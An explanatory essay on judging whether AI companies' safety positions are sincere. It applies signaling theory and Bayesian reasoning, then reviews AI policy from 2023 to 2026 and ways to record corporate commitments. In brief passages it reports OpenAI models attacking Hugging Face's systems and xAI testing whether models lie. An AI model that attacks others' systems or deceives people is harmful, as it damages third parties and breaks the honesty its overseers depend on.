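# Telling sincere from opportunistic corporate AI safety positions by their costs

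## Corporate AI safety positions and the politics around them

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) regularly tell the public how dangerous the technology is, who should have access to it and what governments should do about it. Any such view is a position, even if it promises no action, as in "We take catastrophic risk seriously." A commitment is a narrower kind of position, in which the company states that it will or will not do some specified thing that outsiders can later check, such as "Independent experts will test every model before we release it."

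Positions on safety concern the harm a model might do, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and the precautions its developer takes. Openness can mean disclosing how a company builds and tests a model, or releasing the model with open weights, so that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. People often confuse the two. On regulation, companies say which bills they support, whether federal law should override state law, and whether safety testing should be legally required.

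The main companies are these:

- Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models and has built its public identity around safety.
- OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and began as a nonprofit.
- Google develops its Gemini models through its laboratory Google DeepMind.
- Microsoft sells AI through its software and cloud services and is a major investor in OpenAI.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, was for years the best-known American advocate of open weights.
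- xAI, which some news reports now call SpaceXAI, is Elon Musk's AI company.
- Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang, makes most of the chips on which the others train their models.
- Mistral, a French startup, releases many of its models with open weights.

### Who relies on these positions

Legislators may decide not to pass a law because companies have promised to take the same precautions voluntarily. If the companies don't intend to keep that promise, the public has neither the law nor the precautions. Legislators can also make the opposite mistake and pass a burdensome law because of warnings that a large company issued to hamper smaller rivals.

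Recruits who misjudge a company's safety position risk years of work and some of their reputation. A researcher who joins because of a safety policy cannot take back the capabilities they helped build if the company later fails to follow it. A promise to stop training a model under certain conditions is a promise to forgo revenue, so shareholders who dismiss it lose money if the company keeps its word. Shareholders who trust the promise may find that the company is more exposed to accidents and lawsuits than they thought. Among customers, a hospital puts patients at risk if the product is less well tested than the seller claims, and a government agency may have to rebuild its systems on another supplier's model if the terms of use change.

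### Sincere and opportunistic positions

A company's position is sincere if the company holds it for the stated reasons and would keep it at some real cost to itself. A position is opportunistic if the company holds it because it benefits the company under present conditions, and drops it when the benefit ends. Most positions fall somewhere between these extremes. A company might keep a testing policy that delays each release by two weeks, then abandon it when a rival's launch makes the delay very expensive. That company was not lying when it announced the policy, but there was a limit to the cost it would accept to keep it, and outsiders would like to know that limit.

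Sincere safety positions don't always last longer than opportunistic ones. A founder may keep a policy out of pride long after its stated reasons have stopped convincing anyone, and executives may fully believe their own warnings and still give in at the first threat to a contract. For someone deciding whether to rely on a position, whether the company will keep it usually matters more than why the company holds it. Neither sincerity nor persistence makes a position correct.

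Profiting from a safety warning does not prove that a company is opportunistic. In September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had both warned that advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation, Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what they had to gain. One answer, in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), was that the warnings could give the two companies influence before the midterm elections and improve the reception of their expected stock market listings. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The companies may have been sincere and also have stood to gain from the timing.

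The same administration has voiced opposite suspicions about AI companies' calls for regulation. Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that companies asking for rules might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic. In September 2026, President Donald Trump asked why the leaders of any industry would seek rules that could bankrupt them. Calling for regulation costs a large company little and may earn it a great deal if Vance is right, but few positions could cost it more if Trump is right.

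"The company believes" is also shorthand, because a large AI company includes a chief executive who writes essays, researchers who run the safety tests, lobbyists, sales staff with targets, and investors who want a return. The researchers may sincerely support the safety policy while the lobbyists oppose a bill that would make it compulsory. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 with a public call to pause development, and ABC News described the companies as using his resignation post to advertise their own safety work. Governments are no more consistent. Platformer observed that in the spring of 2026, one group of federal officials was phasing out Anthropic's models while another was trying to give agencies more access to them. It therefore makes more sense to judge one position at one date than to call a whole company sincere, and that judgment depends on who inside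 the company has the power to drop the position.

### What resembles insincerity

A company's position may change because the people behind it change their minds. The federal government's reversal on reviewing models before release is a fairly clear example of a change of mind. Trump's officials mocked the idea in 2025 but were discussing it by May 2026. Platformer traced the change to Anthropic's model Mythos, whose skill at developing ways to break into computer systems led officials to see a national security risk. The officials acted on new evidence even though changing course embarrassed them.

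France's sincerity is harder to judge. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts that the French government proposed bringing general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules some 18 months later. In between, the French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". French officials may have sincerely concluded that the rules would cripple European companies, and the arrival of a promising French company was a fair reason to reconsider the costs, though also a convenient one. A reversal that serves the interests of whoever makes it needs more independent evidence before anyone accepts it as a change of mind.

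A company may sincerely make an offer and be unable to fulfill it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic planned to widen access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, and the White House opposed the plan on security grounds. A customer still waiting for access could not have judged from the delay whether Anthropic's offer was sincere. Less innocently, a company may promise something it already expects to be impossible and later plead difficulty. The difference between the two cases is what the company knew when it made the promise.

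Outsiders can also think a company promised more than it did. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, more than 20 technology companies pledged to curb deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) called the pledge weak on actions the public could measure. According to Kraus, it expired at the end of 2024, and nobody tried to replace it at the next conference. A signatory that stopped work in January 2025 therefore broke no promise. Its failure to renew the pledge is still evidence of how much it cared once the elections had passed, though weaker evidence than a breach would be.

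### The political climate, 2023 to 2026

How much a company stands to lose by taking a safety position depends on the political climate, meaning how far government and public opinion reward or punish that position at the time. When the likely loss is small, sincere and opportunistic companies alike will take the position, so outsiders learn little from it about a company's sincerity.

In July 2023, AI safety had political support in Washington. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by May 2023 Altman was testifying before Congress and warning of human extinction. On July 21, President Joe Biden brought together Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the startup Inflection to announce the pledges in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which included security testing before release. Companies risked little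 by supporting testing, because it earned them an invitation to the White House and carried no stated penalty for failure. It was probably riskier to stay away or to say publicly that the danger was imaginary.

On October 30 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of powerful models with possible military uses to share safety test results with the government (Defense One, 2024). Outsiders could no longer take such sharing as a sign of goodwill, because it was now mandatory.

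**The 2024 election.** Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump began signaling that he would scrap it, and in July 2024 Republicans, who called the order "dangerous", wrote the pledge into their party platform, according to Fortune (2024). Trump won in November. From July onward, before any rule had changed, every company could see that its support for Biden's approach might become a liability within months.

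**January 2025 and the turn to competitiveness.** Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as he confirmed in a letter to the Speaker of the House (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and required officials to suspend, revise or rescind earlier actions that stood in the way. In February Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By June the Commerce Department had renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

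Companies could now favor speed, American leadership and less red tape with little political risk, while asking for binding rules became riskier. Even using the word "safety" was risky because, as Kraus notes, some Republicans heard it as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Kraus does not attribute the whole shift to Trump, because France had changed course before the election.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Musk all attended Trump's inauguration. Chatham House suggested that onlookers could call the industry's shift a "mask-off" moment or attribute it to profit-seeking and fear of losing ground to China. The fear of China should be considered separately, because executives had a real reason to worry more about it after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model and Nvidia lost $600 billion of market value.

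Congress had repeatedly failed to block state AI laws, and DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) describes criticism of those attempts from both parties. On December 11, 2025, Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones, and called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) points out that only Congress can override state law by statute, a step known as preemption. The order relied on pressure instead. By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado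 law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Supporting a state AI safety law now meant opposing the White House. Companies risked little politically by supporting "a national standard", partly because the phrase could equally describe a strict federal law or one with almost no requirements. Supporting child protection also still carried little risk, since Trump exempted state child safety laws from the preemption he asked Congress to enact.

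**May to August 2026.** Federal testing returned to prominence after Mythos, though it had never stopped entirely. On May 5, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Trump was due to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and technology executives (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

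The version of the order that President Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement. Developers may give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and nothing in the order may be read as creating mandatory licensing. The administration finalized the details in August without disclosing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

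Voluntary testing again carried little risk for companies, but calling for compulsory testing was still risky. Limiting military use was riskier than either. The Pentagon was trying to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that threatens a supplier's government business, because the company would not accept "all lawful use" of its models.

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On September 12, Amodei published an essay that cited the attack and called for slower development, and Altman agreed in a post that weekend. Two days later, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially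 bad" things. Huang, who considers the risks overblown, took a call from Trump on stage that day. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) wrote that the matter had become personal in a new way, because Trump now saw the AI boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him credit for it.

Public warnings about AI had therefore come to hurt a company's standing with the White House. They probably did it little harm with voters, and possibly helped. In the spring, Platformer had described a public backlash against data centers and other symbols of AI power, which was putting the administration at odds with its own base. By September, AI had become a political liability, ABC News reported.

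In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. They take control in January 2027, when their committee chairs will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas. If they use those powers on AI companies, those companies will face greater consequences for promises they have broken. Strong AI legislation may also have become more likely, though a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Supporting binding federal rules is therefore probably becoming less risky for companies in their dealings with Congress, but it remains risky with an administration that buys AI models and has temporarily banned one of Anthropic's.

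## Why costs can reveal sincerity

The White House pledges of July 2023 were close to cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that cost the same, usually nothing, whether they are true or false. Cheap talk can be useful, but it is a poor way for outsiders to learn whether an AI company means what it says, which is what they most want to know.

### What free statements can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender makes a statement, the receiver acts on it, and the action affects them both. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can tell the whole truth and be believed if the two want exactly the same thing, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver can do no better than ignore the sender. Between these extremes, the sender reports only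 which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the receiver learns more when their interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist, but the theorem itself was right.

Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows where. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The developer wants them 10 points looser, and each dislikes rules that are too strict as much as rules that are too loose by the same amount. The developer can't credibly report the exact danger, because if it expected the regulator to believe its number, it would understate the danger by 10 points. But it can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 70. If it says "below", the regulator sets strictness at 35, the middle of that range. If it says "above", the regulator sets it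 at 85. A developer whose model sits at exactly 70 wants a strictness of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference between them. At any lower danger it prefers 35, and at any higher danger it prefers 85, so it has no reason to lie. If the developer wanted rules 25 points looser instead of 10, no dividing line would work and the regulator would learn nothing.

A company's claim to be sincere is among the weakest evidence that it is. Sincere and opportunistic companies both want outsiders' trust, so both will say whatever earns it. Outsiders who understand this discount such claims, even the true ones. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) concedes that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, blame-shifting and trying to capture their regulators. He also finds it understandable that most of the public dismissed years of warnings about catastrophe as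 fantasy.

Free labels can also become less informative over time. Gig work platforms let workers state, at no charge, how many hours a week they were available, and at first those who reported high availability got more invitations and signed more contracts. Later, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can costly signals fix hiring*, 88.6% of workers had marked themselves as available for 30 hours or more, however busy they were. These workers accepted invitations barely more often than those who claimed limited time. An AI company's safety label would probably also become less informative if it won contracts and were free to adopt.

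Many corporate statements carry at least a small cost. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik studies cases between cheap talk and the kind of disclosure in which a sender can withhold facts but cannot lie. A safety claim in a stock market filing is one of these intermediate cases, because a false claim can bring lawsuits. A chief executive's essay about the future usually risks only embarrassment.

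### Spence's job market

A costly signal is a statement or act whose cost an insincere sender would be less willing to bear. The standard account comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which is about hiring. An employer can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value and the other produces 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting effort and time as well as money. Education teaches them nothing useful. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold t, and 1 to everyone else.

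A less productive worker earns 1 with no education and nets 2 − t by reaching the education threshold t, so reaching it isn't worthwhile if t is more than 1. A more productive worker also earns 1 with no education but nets 2 − t/2 by reaching the threshold, so reaching it is worthwhile if t is less than 2. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers reach it. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive therefore keeps proving correct, even though education didn't make them more productive.

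When Spence's model is applied to AI companies, sincerity corresponds to productivity, a costly precaution to education, and outsiders' trust to the wage. Sorting the sincere from the opportunistic depends entirely on the differential cost, the gap between what the act costs each type. Spence shows that if both groups faced the same costs, an employer could learn nothing from education, however expensive it was.

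He also describes an outcome in which education is a stable job requirement but employers learn nothing from it, because all workers have it. This happens when employers treat a lack of education as proof of low productivity and the required level is low enough that every worker chooses to reach it. Published safety policies could become similarly uninformative. Once every large developer has one, publishing a policy keeps a company from looking alarming but doesn't distinguish it from the others.

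The analogy is imperfect because Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to have a reason to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies release several models a year and deal with the same legislators, customers and reporters each time, so a broken promise can hurt them later. This makes their statements a little more credible than a stranger's.

### The separating condition

Let R be the reward for being believed: whatever a company gains, in customers, recruits, lighter regulation or a higher share price, when outsiders accept that it is sincere. Let the net cost of an act be its cost to the company minus whatever the company gains from the act in other ways. An act separates sincere from opportunistic companies only when

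net cost to the sincere company ≤ R < net cost to the opportunistic company.

Suppose two companies each have a new model ready, and each would lose $300 million in sales by delaying it for more safety testing. The sincere company values the added safety at $200 million, so its net cost is $100 million. The opportunistic company puts no value on the added safety, so its net cost is the full $300 million.

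| Reward for being believed | Sincere company | Opportunistic company | What a delay shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Releases; delay would lose it $50 million | Releases; delay would lose it $250 million | Neither delays |
| $150 million | Delays and gains $50 million | Releases; delay would lose it $150 million | The company is sincere |
| $400 million | Delays and gains $300 million | Delays and gains $100 million | Nothing |

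The delay costs $300 million in sales in every row, and only the reward, R, changes. As R rises, at first neither company would delay, then only the sincere one would, and then both would. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company is sincere from the size of its sacrifice. Even if the delay cost $3 billion, no value of R could distinguish the two companies if neither cared about the added safety, because both would face the same net cost.

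A safety position can even cost a sincere company more than an opportunistic one. An opportunistic company whose model isn't finished, or which lacks the chips to serve it, loses little by announcing a delay for safety's sake, while a sincere rival with a finished product loses a great deal.

Delays at the leading companies do seem to be expensive. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who argues that a leading model earns good margins only in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay leaves the developer less time to recover its costs. But R has grown as well. It is likely to be high just before a company lists its shares, if the public is worried about AI and investors think a reputation for safety will bring in customers. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described Anthropic in November as a $1 trillion public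 company. If a reputation for safety adds even 1% to that valuation, it is worth $10 billion, and a $300 million delay is a cheap way to protect it. The same delay by a small private company in 2022 would have been much better evidence of sincerity.

### From a signal to a probability

Companies never sort as cleanly as they do in the table. A sincere company may be short of cash that quarter, and an opportunistic one may overestimate how much trust a delay will earn. Spence also expected random variation in costs to stop employers from telling applicants apart perfectly. Outsiders therefore need a way to adjust their opinion in response to a piece of evidence without treating it as conclusive.

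The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the company is sincere than if it is opportunistic. Suppose an observer thinks that 60% of sincere companies in this situation would delay, and that 20% of opportunistic ones would. The likelihood ratio of a delay is then 60/20, or 3.

If the observer initially gives the company a 30% chance of being sincere, the odds are 3 to 7. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 3 here. The new odds are 9 to 7, a probability of 9/16, or about 56%, so the observer now thinks the company is slightly more likely to be sincere than opportunistic.

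If the reward is so large that 90% of sincere companies and 85% of opportunistic ones would delay, the ratio is only 1.06, and a delay would raise the observer's estimate that the company is sincere only from 30% to 31%. Releasing on time is also evidence. In the original case, 40% of sincere companies and 80% of opportunistic ones would release on time, a ratio of one half, so the observer's estimate would fall from 30% to about 18%.

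The percentages are guesses, but they are useful because anyone who calls a delay "proof" must then explain why so few opportunists would have done the same. An observer can multiply in the ratios for further evidence only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea to international politics and distinguished two ways leaders can make themselves believable. A leader ties their hands by making a public threat or promise that voters at home will punish them for breaking. A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He admitted that the model leaves a puzzle, since the reasoning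 that rules out bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on keeping the promise. The sender incurs sunk costs before the promise is tested, whether or not it later keeps its word. Tied-hands costs come afterwards, and only if the sender breaks the promise. The other two combinations are installment costs, which come later whether or not the sender keeps the promise, and reducible costs, which come up front but can be offset by keeping it.

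In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four types of costly signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The brief defines costly signals as statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it failed to make good on them. This definition is less clear than the four types, because it fits tying hands well but sunk costs poorly. A company has already paid a sunk cost and can't recover it by behaving well.

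A company ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing and evaluating its models. It risks nothing if it does the tests, but if it skips them, it may lose customers, staff and the goodwill of legislators, though only if somebody finds out and cares. The White House pledges had no stated penalty, so they constrained companies weakly at best.

The brief's examples of sunk costs include large investments in testing facilities. The labor behind a long safety report is also a sunk cost. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page report in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. By the time anyone read the report, Anthropic could not recover the staff time spent on it. Outsiders could infer that Anthropic had been willing to pay for that much testing, but the expense did not commit it to doing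 the same next time.

Installment costs are spread over months or years. A company incurs them when it agrees to ongoing outside verification of its systems, or for as long as it pauses training, as OpenAI said it did in 2026. Quek points out that a sender that is able to stop can quit after a few installments, so a promise of this sort may need the support of tied hands, meaning a penalty for backing out. For example, a verification contract with a large cancellation fee is more credible than a press release announcing a verification contract.

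For reducible costs, the brief suggests investment in more interpretable models, meaning models whose internal workings people can inspect. Suppose a company pays extra to build one and promises to inspect it carefully before each release. If it does the inspections, the investment makes them cheaper and more useful, so the company recovers some of its money. If it drops them, it has wasted the investment. The investment therefore costs a sincere company less than an opportunistic one. However, if interpretable models also sell better, an opportunist gets its money back through sales and the difference disappears.

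Quek tested the four types of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. Each read that a fictional Country X had threatened war over territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a ten-point scale, to its threat. They then rated how likely X was to follow through. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than no cost, while a cost of 10 was much more convincing. Reducible costs raised credibility even at 2. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament. It found that tying hands and sinking costs both influenced how leaders, as well as the public, judged a country's resolve.

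These experiments measure whether people believe a costly signal, but not whether they are right to believe it. An earlier experiment by Quek suggests that people can fail to respond to a signal even when it is informative. Senders with strong resolve were more likely to sink costs, yet receivers gave way just as often when senders had not done so.

### *Decoding Intentions* and OpenAI's board

One of the brief's three case studies compares how OpenAI and Anthropic released their language models. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and the company's attempts to reduce them. The brief reports that researchers liked the card, but that it was less effective as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because other actions overshadowed it, mainly the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key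 research preview and built it on a model that some customers already used. Its success caused such urgency among competitors that Google created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster.

Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The brief classes the lost revenue as an installment cost. It says the delay made Anthropic's safety commitments more believable by showing that the company was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

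The strength of that evidence depends on what an opportunistic Anthropic would have done. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how much money a chatbot could make, so the delay probably looked less expensive to Anthropic when it began than it does in hindsight. A young company may also have had practical reasons to wait, and the story of its restraint later helped it recruit. But if Anthropic expected few outsiders to notice the delay, then R was close to zero, and a company that gives up money when it expects little notice is more likely to be sincere. The delay also did not prevent a race. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

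OpenAI had also given up sales to be cautious. According to its system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI had been testing and improving it since then. The release came about seven months after training ended. Some of that work made GPT-4 a better product as well as safer, so the net cost was lower than seven months of lost sales. The same caveat applies to Claude.

Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the brief came out. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had reprimanded her for it, arguing that criticism from a director carries a lot of weight and that the paper could harm the company while federal regulators were investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the brief as academic research on how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies. Her description fits the brief, whose other two case studies concern military AI and governments'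 promotion of democratic values, and whose stated purpose is to help policymakers. But Altman's concern was also reasonable, because readers could easily take a director's unflattering comparison of her own company with its closest rival as inside knowledge.

That November the board fired Altman. He returned within days, and Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley lost their seats. CBS News recounted these events when both women testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* connects the brief to one of the directors' complaints, that Altman had lied to another board member about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner. Under cross-examination about testimony of this kind, Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy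 businessperson", according to The Mendocino Voice.

The brief was at most part of the cause of the firing, and perhaps a small part. Robertson and Lopatto reported from the trial that Toner testified the decision resulted from a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candor, rather than any single action. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, said he had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

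The testimony comes from a lawsuit in which everyone had something to gain. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI argued that Musk was suing mainly to damage a competitor of xAI. None of this is relevant to whether the brief read the two releases correctly.

### Where the theory runs into trouble

Rich companies can afford signals that poor ones cannot. In the worked example, a sincere startup would come out $50 million ahead by delaying when R is $150 million, but if it has only $60 million in the bank, it may not survive the $300 million in lost sales. A large company can absorb the loss, and it may also gain more from being believed because it has more customers to reassure. Judging by visible sacrifice alone therefore favors large companies. Spence found a related problem. A cost difference between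 the types is necessary to tell them apart, but not sufficient. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would be too little to distinguish the better workers, and three would not be worth it to them. A company that can delay a release only by six months or not at all may face the same problem.

Outsiders also have to ask what else would have led a company to act the same way. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. That ability plainly worried people, since the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve summoned America's biggest banks to discuss the risks after Anthropic unveiled the model. But the article *Release tension* calls staggered release "more than just an act of public service". That much official attention is also excellent publicity for a product, so R was probably high. Within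 a week, OpenAI announced that it would also offer a model with advanced hacking skills only to vetted users. Either OpenAI had the same worry, or a restricted release required so little sacrifice that any company could copy it.

Later in 2026 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI described the limited preview as a "short-term step" toward broader access. Almost any company would comply with such a request, whatever it thought about safety, so compliance is about as likely from an opportunistic company as from a sincere one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

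A long, careful risk report is weaker evidence of effort now that generative AI can help write it. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and startup investment, argues that signals are credible insofar as they demand different amounts of knowledge and effort from different senders, and that generative AI makes them much easier to produce. In its experiments, giving senders access to ChatGPT made employers and investors 4% to 9% less accurate in their screening, though accuracy improved in some settings. AI companies have especially good access to such tools. The tests behind a report still cost money, so outsiders would learn more from checking those tests than from the report's length.

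R also varies by audience, because different audiences reward different things. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal works only if the community receiving it interprets it as the sender intended. A delay may reassure safety researchers but annoy shareholders. Nolan describes Anthropic as losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it, even as it became a public company. A gesture large enough to win those allies back might make investors lose confidence, so the total reward could be negative even for a sincere company. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may count costs differently from governments and that not all signals are intentional. An observer can therefore easily misjudge both sides of the separating condition.

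Finally, a sincere company may choose not to signal. In Spence's example, if half the workers belong to each group, signaling leaves even the more productive workers worse off. They would earn 1.5 if nobody signaled, but they keep less than that after paying for education. A company that cares about safety might reasonably decide that $100 million is better spent on unpublicized research than on a sacrifice designed for outsiders to see. Silence is therefore weak evidence of opportunism, and it is weaker still when the available signals don't make a model safer.

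Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, gives two more reasons why a well-meaning developer might hold back. The information that would prove its good conduct may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses, and limiting its own future choices may take away flexibility it needs. He suggests neutral auditors who could vouch for a company's claims without publishing all the evidence, and laws requiring every developer to share certain information so that no company takes the commercial risk alone. Such laws would help outsiders find out how safe a model is, but sincere and opportunistic developers would both have to comply, so sharing that information would no longer help outsiders tell them apart.

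## Recording promises and scoring delivery

An outsider has to know exactly what a company promised before estimating what the promise cost it. Reporters shorten promises and companies change their websites, so the practical first step is to copy each statement word for word into its own entry in a dated register before anyone judges it.

### What an entry records

One of the promises in the White House commitments of 2023 would look like this in a register:

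| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" |
| Speaker and date | Seven companies in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 |
| Audience | The White House and the public |
| Trigger | Release of a model more powerful than the industry frontier (July text) or than the company's own best model (September text) |
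| Deadline | "Immediately", in the White House's announcement |
| Expiry | When regulations on substantially the same issues come into force |
| Who can change it | The company, at no stated penalty |
| Sign of a breach | A covered model comes out with no report, or with a report that omits its limitations |

The two versions of the trigger show why exact wording matters. The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* A company that stayed behind its rivals could sign that text without taking on any obligations. The September text fixed this by comparing each new model with its developer's previous best.

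It also matters when a promise expires. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies said they intended their commitments to last until regulations replaced them. Neither Biden's departure from office nor Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order put such regulations in place, so a company that stopped honoring its commitments in 2025 could not say they had expired.

The "who can change it" field is easy to get wrong when a company has two similar documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains detailed safety promises, but it is voluntary and Anthropic can rewrite it. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the compliance framework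 significantly thinner. Anthropic says the voluntary policy describes best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. A register that merged the two documents would make the voluntary promises look enforceable.

A vague trigger lets a company decide whether its promise applies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher reads OpenAI's safety framework as requiring models with that rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to their developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. OpenAI may have drafted the rule badly or reinterpreted it to ship on time, and no independent body existed to settle the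 question before release.

The newest large entry is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September 2026 after meeting Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the four-point plan centers on independent audits and "robust internal controls". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the standards as voluntary. Anyone entering this pledge in a register should check who chooses the auditors, when the first audit is due and whether the public will see the results, since the phrase "morally binding" doesn't specify any of these.

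### Sorting the entries

Each entry then goes into one of four categories: commitment, conditional commitment, goal or opinion. A conditional commitment takes effect only if a stated event occurs. A goal is a result the company says it will work toward, without defining what would count as reaching it. An opinion contains no promise.

The word "commit" does not distinguish commitments from goals. The White House text has companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is a goal, because nobody could say what would break it. Wang and colleagues had to invent a test, asking whether a company identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. By contrast, xAI made a conditional commitment in August 2025 when it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called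 MASK. An outsider could check compliance using only the model's score on that test.

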